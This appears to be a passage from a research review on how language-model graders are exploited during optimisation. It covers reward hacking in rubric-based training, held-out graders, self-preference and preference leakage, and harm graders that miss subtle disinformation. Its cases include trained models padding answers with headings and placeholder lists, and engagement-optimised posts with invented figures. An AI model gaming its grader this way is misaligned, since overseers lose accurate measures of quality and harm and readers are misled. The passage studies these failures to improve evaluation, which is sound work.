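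The experiment included an offline grader, a second copy of GPT-3.5 that judged each essay without seeing the conversation and had no influence on later drafts. If GPT-3.5 favoured this kind of prose regardless of context, the offline copy should have given inflated scores too, but its scores stayed close to those of the human raters. The difference between the two copies' scores therefore isolates the effect of the conversation, and any remaining difference between the offline copy and the humans would reflect the model's fixed bias.

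Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and grader could see. When both saw the same number, the grader's scores drifted away from the human ones. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though one side had more information than in the shortest matched condition. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and grader, being the same model, misread the rubric in the same way. Using the same model can't be sufficient to cause the drift, because the offline copy was the same model too. The shared conversation seems to have triggered the misreading. Pan and colleagues never paired different models, so their results don't show whether that would have helped. GPT-4 showed a milder version of the problem.

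*Review Arcade* (2026) had a language model edit research papers in response to reviews by Qwen3.6-35B. After ten rounds, the review scores had risen significantly, even when the instructions forbade profound changes to the content. The study concedes that it is hard to tell whether the papers improved or the edits gamed the reviewer.

### From maths and essays to engagement

Most of the evidence on how graders' errors affect training comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most used mathematical tasks. The basic mechanism should carry over to engagement, since it needs only a model that varies its output and a grader with consistent errors. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes successive versions of a commercial social chatbot, gives a direct example. At version 12, the model that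 predicted users' preferences rated the new chatbot higher in more than 70% of comparisons, but engagement among real users fell.

The numbers are another matter, because El and Zou train their authors quite differently. Their author writes two posts per article and trains once on the winners. Suppose a share *p* of posts has some feature, and posts with the feature beat posts without it a share *w* of the time. The feature's share among the winners is then

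*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*

If *w* is one half, the share of posts with the feature stays the same. If those posts always win, their share almost doubles, which is the most a single round of selection can do. Every article yields one winner and every winner counts the same, so there is also no equivalent of the hard maths problem.

The majority vote strengthens weak biases, though. Suppose each simulated reader has a 60% chance of preferring a post with a list to one without. If the twenty readers vary independently, the post with the list will win about 81% of the time, counting ties as half. A feature with this advantage that appears in 10% of posts would then appear in about 16% of the training posts, while one that appears in 1% would reach only 1.6%. As with exposure, the author's existing habits gain the most.

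Qwen's measured disinformation rate rose from a pooled baseline of about 2.2% to 3.97% after rejection fine-tuning. For selection alone to produce that rise, posts with invented figures would have had to win about nine contests in ten. The trained author may not exactly match the mix in its training posts, and some of the rise may be noise. But it seems more likely that the author learned a broader habit, such as using more figures of every kind, and that extra errors came with it. Counting all the figures in the posts, right and wrong, would help settle this.

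Pan and colleagues' offline grader would be of little use in El and Zou's experiment. The simulated readers there already judge each pair of posts without any history, so a fresh copy of gpt-4o-mini would have the same preferences. Detecting those preferences requires a different model or human judges.

The idea of a grader's error is the hardest to transfer from maths answers to social media posts. A maths answer is right or wrong regardless of the grade it gets, but a post has no correct number of likes, so a simulated reader errs only when it fails to predict a real audience's choices. El and Zou's simulated readers see the competing posts without the article, so a plausible invented figure can affect their choices as much as a true one. Real people usually haven't read the article either. If they would also have liked the post with the invented figure, the simulated readers predicted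 engagement correctly, and the model writing the posts became less truthful without exploiting its grader.

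## What does re-scoring with a held-out grader reveal?

In a maths experiment, researchers can keep an exact answer checker out of training and use it to test whether the author model is really improving. Social-media posts have no answer key, so researchers use a second language model as the held-out grader. They save the author at regular intervals during optimisation and have each saved version respond to the same set of prompts. The training grader and the held-out grader both score every output, which gives two curves of average score against training steps. If both curves rise, the author has learned something that both graders reward. If the training grader's curve keeps rising while the other levels off or falls, the later gains probably come from grader exploitation.

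Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted the pair of curves that later studies copied. Their graders were reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single score. Measuring true quality with human ratings would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller ones on its labels. When they optimised language models against the smaller reward models, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the scores from the smaller ones kept rising.

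For a system that keeps the best of several drafts, they found that the gold score follows

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the author's original outputs, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

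Gao and colleagues' experiment defined true quality as the gold model's score, so a fall in that score was a real loss of quality. An ordinary held-out grader is another model with its own errors, so a fall in its score may not reflect a real loss.

### A three-family panel and the exploitation rate

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question has a rubric, and the reward is the weighted share of its criteria that the training grader marks as met. In each subject, one run used gpt-4o-mini as the training grader, and an otherwise identical run used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model.

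The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, from three developers. On the untrained author's answers, gpt-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

With gpt-4o-mini as the training grader, the training score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown a substantial improvement but missed that the last 200 steps added nothing. El and Zou report scores only from before and after training, so their results can't show whether a gain peaked partway through.

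To measure how much of the new credit was undeserved, Mahmoud and colleagues compared versions saved 25 steps apart, using 300 test questions per subject. For each criterion, let *N* be 1 if the training grader credits it now but didn't at the previous save, and 0 otherwise. Let *R* be 1 if all three panel members reject it now, and let *w* be its weight in the rubric. Then

exploitation rate = Σ *wNR* / Σ *wN*

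If the training grader newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The results were:

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical result with gpt-4o-mini also held for larger author models. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

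Counting only new credits excludes undeserved credit that the untrained author already received. Requiring a unanimous rejection makes the measure conservative, although three graders can still make the same mistake. But the rate is a share of new credits, so it can rise even if the author hasn't learned new ways to exploit the grader. When real improvement stops, more of the new credits come from random variation between answers, and a larger share of them may be wrong. This could explain part of the rise under gpt-4o-mini, because the panel's score had stopped improving.

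The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders against medical and science experts, using about 3,200 labels per subject. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and gpt-4o-mini about 75. GPT-OSS-120B therefore agrees with the experts about as well as the panel members do. The panel rejects 15–21% of GPT-OSS-120B's new credits, and some of those rejections may be wrong. The experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, so the test also doesn't show how accurate the panel is on the trained author's answers.

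An outside benchmark supports the main finding. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the trained models' answers to 1,000 of them. The model trained with gpt-4o-mini as its grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%). The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as its grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The questions and rubrics were new, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as both training graders, and each configuration had only one training run.

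The two training graders made similar kinds of mistakes. They credited criteria that an answer only partly met, read claims into the answer that it never made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. gpt-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a measure that needs no grader. They had the author model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. The measure's correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and in the medical run with gpt-4o-mini both peaked at the same step. It would be hard to use in an engagement experiment, where there is no written rubric for what makes a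 post engaging.

### When the held-out score falls

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with gpt-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only held-out grader. Every 20 training steps, both graders scored Qwen's answers to HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 questions not used in training. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as gpt-4o-mini, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training answer.

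Both graders' scores for the author rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while gpt-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44.

The medical decline was only about three points, and the highest point of a noisy curve tends to overstate the true peak. The evidence is more convincing in a separate run on science questions, where Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%, far too much to attribute to a lucky peak. The author might also have become worse at unfamiliar questions in general, but that wouldn't explain why gpt-4o-mini's score rose on the same answers.

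The graders disagreed almost entirely in one direction. At step 600 of the medical run, gpt-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected 41.5% of all criteria, while the reverse was true of only 2.5%. Late in training, the answers had also become largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question ran to the length limit. These changes are especially useful evidence because they don't depend on Claude's judgement.

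Yang and colleagues then tried to prevent the decline by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step, so the author couldn't rely on any one criterion being rewarded. When they removed about half the criteria, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peaks barely changed in medicine and rose by about two points in science. This fits the explanation that the author had been learning shortcuts for fixed criteria, though they ran nearly every configuration only once.

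These two studies are not fully independent, because they share a company, a collection of training questions and a family of author models. But similar results have come from elsewhere. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that in maths, where true accuracy can serve as the check, the training grader's reward rose while accuracy fell.

In both rubric studies, the exploited grader was gpt-4o-mini, which El and Zou also used as their audience. The rubric results are therefore a good reason to re-score El and Zou's posts with a different engagement grader. They don't show that those posts exploited the audience, because checking criteria is a different task from choosing a post to like, and El and Zou's single round of selection applies much less pressure than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

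### Why a constant bias cancels

A held-out grader can be badly biased and still measure change correctly, provided that its bias stays the same. Suppose its score is *H* = *Q* + *c*, where *Q* is true quality and *c* is a constant bias. Subtracting the start from the end gives

*H*(end) − *H*(start) = [*Q*(end) + *c*] − [*Q*(start) + *c*] = *Q*(end) − *Q*(start)

A constant bias in a grader doesn't change the shape of its score curve, so if Claude is always 30 points too harsh, the whole curve is simply 30 points too low. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they shifted each reward model's scores so that the untrained author's average was zero. Lyu and colleagues measure exploitation as a rise from step 0, which excludes the grader's initial errors. For the same reason, Yang and colleagues look at how their two graders' curves move and don't interpret the size of the gap between them.

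Constant error rates also shrink the changes that a yes-or-no grader measures. The measured change is the true change multiplied by *J*, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Suppose that the author improves by 20 points, and that *J* is 0.8 for the training grader and 0.5 for the held-out one. The first measures a gain of 16 points and the second a gain of 10, so the gap widens by 6 points without any exploitation. A widening gap is therefore weak evidence of exploitation by itself. Curves that move in opposite directions are stronger evidence, because constant error rates can't reverse the sign of a change for any grader that does better than chance. Yang and colleagues' curves move in opposite directions after the held-out peak.

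### Biases that grow with the author's style

If the bias changes during optimisation, it no longer cancels:

*H*(end) − *H*(start) = [*Q*(end) − *Q*(start)] + [*c*(end) − *c*(start)]

Suppose graders score news posts out of 100, and the posts' true quality is 50 throughout. The only change is that the author learns to write lists, which go from 10% of its posts to 60%. In this invented example, every grader has a bias that applies only to lists, and two of the three also have one that applies to every post:

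| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Training grader (+8 for every post, +10 more for lists) | 59 | 64 | +5 |
| Held-out grader A (−5 for every post, +4 for lists) | 45.4 | 47.4 | +2 |
| Held-out grader B (−6 for lists) | 49.4 | 46.4 | −3 |

The biases that apply to every post cancel, but the list biases don't. The quality of the posts doesn't change, yet Grader A appears to confirm two-fifths of the training grader's gain. Grader B's scores fall as the training grader's rise, which looks like a typical case of exploitation that damages quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument holds if the bias is constant but not if it depends on what the author writes, so they also examined the disputed criteria and the answers themselves.

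A changing bias can be large in practice. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) used software tests as the standard for evaluating coding agents, which are AI systems that fix software bugs. After one upgrade, the share of bugs fixed fell by 0.4 points when measured by the tests, but rose by 8.0 points when graded by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 points when graded by GPT-6 Sol. Both graders' scores therefore showed an improvement that the tests did not, although the experiment did not optimise against either grader.

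Li also compared 35 agents on the same bugs and found that graders accepted failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, with a difference of 21 to 26 points between the top and bottom halves. This is a correlation across existing agents, and it may not hold for one author during training. If it does, a held-out grader will accept a larger share of failed fixes as the author becomes more skilled, and its curve will overstate the improvement.

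In Li's data, correcting for this by applying the grader's error rates on early outputs to later ones raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 points to 19.5. The correction assumes that the error rates stayed the same, and where they changed, it magnifies the mistake. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a grader's errors on the author's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

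A held-out grader can also miss damage if it rewards the same habit as the training grader. Wang and colleagues planted a preference for self-praise in their training grader, and the model trained with this grader fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's evaluator shares some of the preferences their models learned to exploit.

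### The same graders without the rubric

Changing the grader can't reveal a fault in the grading question that every grader answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for such faults on the medical author trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader. They had the three panel models compare its answers with the untrained author's, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained author's answers on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained author's on 78.4% when it didn't.

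The average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show where the trained author lost ground:

| | Untrained author | Trained author |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a plausible reason for this. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it might go wrong. The author responded by writing longer answers, which grew from an average of about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more of the "should contain" criteria tended to include more false claims, but the share of claims that were false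 was no higher.

Any number of held-out graders could apply this rubric correctly and agree that the author had improved, but the rubric is a poor measure of improvement.

The question without the rubric is also slanted. Its instructions tell graders to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This makes the longer answers more likely to lose, and no doctors compared the same pairs. The gap also varied with the questions, with the trained author's overall rating 1.02 points below the untrained author's on the main test questions but only 0.24 points below on HealthBench. The comparison shows that the verdict depends heavily on what graders are asked to value, but not which verdict is right.

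El and Zou's disinformation probe has a narrower version of this problem because it covers only quantitative claims. If a post about the Ellery fire gets the number of injured right but invents an accusation against the owners, a careful grader should answer "no", and so should any replacement grader. Catching the accusation requires a broader question, such as whether the post makes any claim that the article doesn't support. Changing the question and the grader separately lets researchers tell which change affected the result.

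### When the held-out grader measures harm

Optimisation doesn't target the harm grader, so there is no optimised harm score to compare with a held-out one. With a second harm grader, neither score is optimised, so a disagreement between them is harder to interpret. If one score rises and the other stays flat, the first grader may be mislabelling a new style as harmful, or the second may be missing a new kind of harm.

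A quality grader that becomes more lenient exaggerates the author's gain, whereas a harm grader that becomes more lenient conceals a rise in harm. Suppose true harm goes from 2% to 5%, but the new harmful posts are more convincing and the false-negative rate goes from 20% to 60%. Ignoring false positives, the measured rate goes from only 1.6% to 2.0%, which hides most of the increase. A shift in that direction is plausible, since a change of style alone raised false-negative rates in *Know Thy Judge*. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that harm graders tested on one model's outputs do worse on another's, and suggests that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence. Posts written to win likes are more likely to contain subtle harm.

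Harm curves also rest on far fewer cases. Each point on Yang and colleagues' medical curves averages roughly 12,000 verdicts on individual criteria, whereas Qwen's disinformation in El and Zou's experiment rose from 17 flagged posts to 49. With so few flags, it makes sense to compare the graders post by post, because two graders can produce the same harm rate while flagging mostly different posts.

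The exploitation rate can be adapted for this. Researchers would take the articles where the harm grader flagged the final post but not the original, and calculate the share of those final posts that a reference panel unanimously clears. For Qwen, that means checking at most 49 posts. A high share would suggest that much of the rise is false alarms. To find harm that the first grader missed, the panel would also have to grade the other 975 final posts. It would have to grade the original posts the same way, because correcting only the final count would bias the trend.

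The panel's voting rule also affects how many posts count as harmful. Requiring all three graders to flag a post will tend to miss real harm, while requiring only one will produce more false alarms. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results and use it for both the original and the final posts.

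## Do graders favor their own model family, and can that create a false trend?

A held-out grader can still be a poor check if it comes from the same family as the model it grades. Language models often give extra credit to text that resembles their own. Self-preference is a grader giving its own text more credit than the quality explains, and family preference is a grader doing this for text from other models in its family. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious form, in which a grader favours a model that learned from the grader's text, even if a different developer built it.

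Self-preference and family preference should not have affected El and Zou's untrained author models, because the graders came from a different developer. Preference leakage could have affected some of the trained models, because they were trained with text feedback, which used comments written by gpt-4o-mini.

### Telling bias from quality

A grader that ranks its own family first may do so because that family's answers are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answer the same 500 prompts, then had each model compare the two sets of answers. Qwen's answers won 52.3% of the comparisons when Qwen was the grader and 50.0% when Llama was. A panel of three other models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable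 answers and found that much of the preference strong models show for their own answers reflects better quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a way to remove answer quality from the comparison. They used four families of openly available models: Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied a candidate, which answered 194 open-ended prompts, and a grader, which compared every pair of candidates in both orders. No grader saw its own text, so any favouritism was family preference. Across all prompts, the six pairs, two orders and four graders produced 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if the grader chose it in both orders, 0 if the grader chose its rival in both, and 0.5 if the choice changed with the order. A candidate's support from a grader is its average score against the other three candidates.

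The obvious measure of bias, which they call row-wise, is the support a grader gives its own family minus the average support it gives the others. Their corrected measure holds the candidate fixed and changes the grader. It is the support a grader gives its own family's candidate minus the average support the other three graders give that candidate.

The Qwen grader gave the Qwen candidate 0.620. Each grader's four support figures add up to 2, because every comparison shares out one point, so the other three candidates averaged (2 − 0.620)/3 = 0.460. The other three graders gave the Qwen candidate 0.544 on average. The two measures are then

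row-wise = 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160

corrected = 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076

The row-wise measure makes the Qwen grader look 16 points biased. But the other graders also liked Qwen's answers, and only 7.6 points are peculiar to the Qwen grader. The same sums for all four families give:

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average from the other graders | Row-wise | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.16 | 0.076 |
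| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.06 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.06 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.00 | 0.076 |

Yi wrote the weakest answers, which hid its grader's bias completely in the row-wise measure. Its corrected lift is the same as Qwen's.

A little algebra explains why. Write the support that grader *g* gives candidate *f* as

*P*(*g*, *f*) = ½ + *b*(*f*) + γ(*g*, *f*)

where *b* is the candidate's general strength and γ is whatever is special to that pairing. Strengths average zero across the four families, so the other three candidates average −*b*(*f*)/3. Subtracting that from *b*(*f*) leaves 4/3 of *b*(*f*) in the row-wise score. In the corrected score, both terms contain the same *b*(*f*), which cancels and leaves only 4/3 of γ(*f*, *f*). The row-wise scores correlate with the candidates' estimated ability at *r* = 0.95, and the corrected ones at −0.24. With only four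 families, neither correlation would prove much without the algebra.

The corrected lifts run from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and average 6.7. Graders therefore favor their own family more than outside graders do, but the outside graders could be the ones in error. To check this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They then ran a regression on 248 pairs on which two annotators agreed, with and without the human verdict. The coefficient for a shared family went from 0.370 to 0.382, so a shared family multiplied the odds of winning by roughly 1.45 in both cases.

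This check is weaker than it looks because all four graders judged every pair. The human verdict on each pair was therefore the same for the family's own grader as for the outsiders, and adding it to the regression could hardly have changed the coefficient. A more informative test would take the pairs on which the family's own grader and the outsiders disagree and count how often people side with each.

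The size of the lift is also less certain than its direction. Without the Qwen grader, the average falls to 3.7 points. But 55.4% of the comparisons flipped when the answers swapped places, and counting those as draws erases any family preference in them. Among comparisons that did not flip, the lift was 21.1 points, but that subset contains far more of Qwen's judgments than Gemma's.

### Familiar text

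Graders may favour text they can easily predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and the average shows how familiar the text is to that model. In the data from Awuni and colleagues, graders assigned a typical token a probability of about 50% when the candidate was from their own family, and about 25% when it wasn't.

They added this measure to a regression that already controlled for quality, length and style. The coefficient for a shared family dropped by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, which cut the odds advantage from about 35% to 12%. Familiarity doesn't necessarily cause 61% of the bias, because a shared idea of what a good answer looks like could make same-family text both more predictable and better liked. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also shift for purely mathematical reasons when a new variable is added.

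Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found a weaker link between self-preference and how predictable the text was. Self-preference was more closely related to the length of an answer and to the grader's ability to recognise its own text. Their graders checked answers against narrow yes-or-no criteria, which may leave less room for an easy-to-read style to influence the verdict than an open choice between two answers does.

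Graders can also be biased without being able to identify the source of the text they are grading. Li, Sun and colleagues asked graders to identify answers from models trained on the graders' own text, and the graders did little better than guessing. The answers did contain detectable traces of their source, because a small classifier trained for the purpose could tell which of three models had supplied the training data 82.4% of the time.

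### Which graders have the bias?

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias against human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded the answers, and three trained annotators also scored every answer. A regression estimated how much extra credit each grader gave its own answers and its family's, after adjusting for the grader's general leniency and how closely its scores followed the human ones. GPT and Claude graders gave their families extra credit, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. The effects were small, but self-preference was about as large as the gap that might separate two leading models (0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1).

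Llama is the only family in both this study and *Who Judges Matters*, where its lift was positive but the smallest of the four. The difference in method could explain the disagreement. In tests of instruction-following, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when graders chose between two answers than when they scored each separately. A forced choice can therefore reveal a preference too weak to change a score. This matters more for El and Zou's simulated readers, which choose between posts, than for their harm grader.

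Pombal and colleagues also tested graders on the medical benchmark HealthBench. Compared with the majority verdict of five models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would predict, and the small Gemma-4B gave itself nearly 11 more. They also see family effects among the Gemma graders, but Gemma-27B overrated Gemma-4B by 4.4 points while the unrelated Qwen-30B overrated it by 4.9, which weakens part of that reading. Llama graders again showed no strong preference. GPT-5 slightly underrated the other OpenAI model in the test, which doesn't fit the family preference that Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in older GPT graders.

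Newer models still have the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven graders placed it. The figure was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. The physician review is incomplete, so these figures compare each model's ranking only with the other graders' rankings.

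The two graders from one family placed that family's answers 1.27 positions higher than graders from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each grader's ranking of its own answer. If the sibling model had shown no preference, the average would have been about half as large. The two published averages imply that a sibling ranked an answer about 1.2 positions higher than graders from other families did, and that the model that wrote it ranked it about 1.4 positions higher. In this experiment, swapping a grader for its sibling would have removed very little of the bias.

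Some graders prefer other models' answers to their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired answers that two benchmark models had scored as nearly equal, and measured how often each of 20 models consistently chose its own. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers most strongly. Yet in a coding test by Pombal and colleagues, it was 1.78 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated model families.

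Part of the reported bias is probably an artefact. Some studies count how often a grader prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong. Graders tend to be wrong on hard questions, where an unsure grader may pick its own answer by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known papers with a control for this, and uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The objection applies less when different graders judge the same answer, as in the comparisons by Awuni and Ansari and their colleagues.

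With results this mixed, a bias figure from one study is a poor guide to another experiment. Measuring the bias on the experiment's own outputs is safer and can be quick. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes such a check, holding the candidate family fixed. The Gemma and Llama graders favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while the Qwen grader marked its own family down by 2.8.

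### How a preference becomes a trend

A grader's fixed preference shifts the level of a score but not its trend. It would matter even less in El and Zou's contests, because if gpt-4o-mini simply favored Qwen's style, the posts from before and after training would both benefit.

A grader's preference for its own style can create a false trend when optimisation moves the author's style towards the grader's, because only the later posts then get the extra credit. Li, Sun and colleagues show that training can cause this shift. They had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the copies' answers against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate from its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates from the two teachers being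 compared. For the copies trained on GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%, so if the average win rate were 50%, a copy's own teacher would give it about 62%. But the score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't always occur.

Leakage grew with the share of the training data that the teacher had written, and there was no clear safe level. An author that absorbs more of its grader's text as training goes on could therefore gain credit steadily without getting any better. The training method mattered too:

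| How the model learned from the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's answers | 23.6% |
| Trained on the teacher's choices between two existing answers | 5.2% |
| Saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt | −2.7% |

El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning resembles the middle row, because gpt-4o-mini only chooses between posts the author wrote. Text feedback is closer to the top row, though its roughly 20,000 comments don't train the author to write posts in gpt-4o-mini's words.

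The possible effect is large enough to matter. The average family lift of 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters* is bigger than three of El and Zou's four social-media gains. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and it assumes the trained model becomes as familiar to the grader as a model from the grader's own family. El and Zou's results give leakage mixed support. Text feedback beat rejection fine-tuning for Qwen but not for Llama. In sales, human participants also preferred the text-feedback model's pitches, so leakage can't explain all of that gain.

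Revision in context carries a related risk if the same model writes and grades. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) tested six model families and found that self-bias grew as models refined their own drafts. The text became more fluent but not necessarily better on the intended measure, such as translation accuracy. External feedback reduced the bias.

To check whether an author model is drifting towards its grader, researchers could train a classifier like the one Li, Sun and colleagues used to tell gpt-4o-mini's posts from Qwen's, then run it on posts from versions of the author saved during training. If the share of posts it attributes to gpt-4o-mini stays flat, growing familiarity probably didn't cause the engagement gain.

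### When the harm grader is a relative too

For a harm grader, extra credit means leniency towards familiar text, which lowers the measured harm rate. If both graders favour familiar text and belong to the same family, the direction of the error depends on how the author's style changes:

| Author's style | Engagement score | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | No false trend | Too low throughout; a real rise looks smaller |
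| Moves towards the graders' | False gain | A real rise shrinks or disappears |
| Moves away from the graders' | A real gain looks smaller | False rise |

The middle row is the most worrying for safety, because the author appears to become more engaging with little added harm. The last row could occur if the author starts out in the harm grader's model family and then learns a style unfamiliar to the grader. Suppose 5% of the author's posts are harmful throughout, and the grader misses 40% of these at first but only 20% later. Ignoring false positives, measured harm rises from 3% to 4% even though the actual rate hasn't changed.

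El and Zou's two graders belong to the same model family. If text feedback moved Qwen's style towards theirs, and gpt-4o is more lenient towards familiar text, its count would understate the rise in disinformation. Growing leniency therefore can't explain why Qwen's rate went up. It could in principle explain why Llama's rate fell, but gpt-4o would have to miss almost three in ten of the posts it would previously have flagged, which would be a very large change for style alone to cause.

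All this assumes that harm labels behave like quality scores, which no published study seems to have tested directly. In the nearest evidence, Pombal and colleagues found that criteria describing faults were more prone to self-preference than criteria describing merits. A harm question also describes a fault. But nearly half of the graders tested by Yang, Hu and colleagues marked down their own style. Such a grader might flag posts that resemble its own writing more often, which would reverse every direction in the table.

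### What reduces the bias?

The simplest precaution is to reserve one model family for evaluation, as *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests, though the paper warns that models from different developers still share much of their training data. Using a grader less closely related to the teacher does reduce preference leakage. The leakage score fell from 23.6% when the teacher was the grader to 8.9% with a closely related model, and to 2.8% with an older series from the same developer.

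Grading panels that mix model families also help. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among graders from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and that including accurate graders mattered more than including many families. However, Awuni and colleagues found that when one grader on a panel shared a family with one of the candidates, 18.5% of the verdicts differed from those of a balanced panel.

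Changes to the grader's instructions work less reliably. Li, Sun and colleagues measured how much more often a grader wrongly preferred a related model's answer than an unrelated one's, using human verdicts as the standard. The gap was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 when the grader was warned about bias, and 15.6 when it was asked to reason first. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports a clearer benefit from long reasoning, but Pombal and colleagues found none on instruction-following, and Yang, Hu and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. They had more success making graders choose a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average across four strongly biased graders, although one grader's drop of 69.9% accounts for much of that. Hiding the models' names does not remove the bias. The graders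 in the medical study were biased without the names, and showing them reduced the bias slightly.

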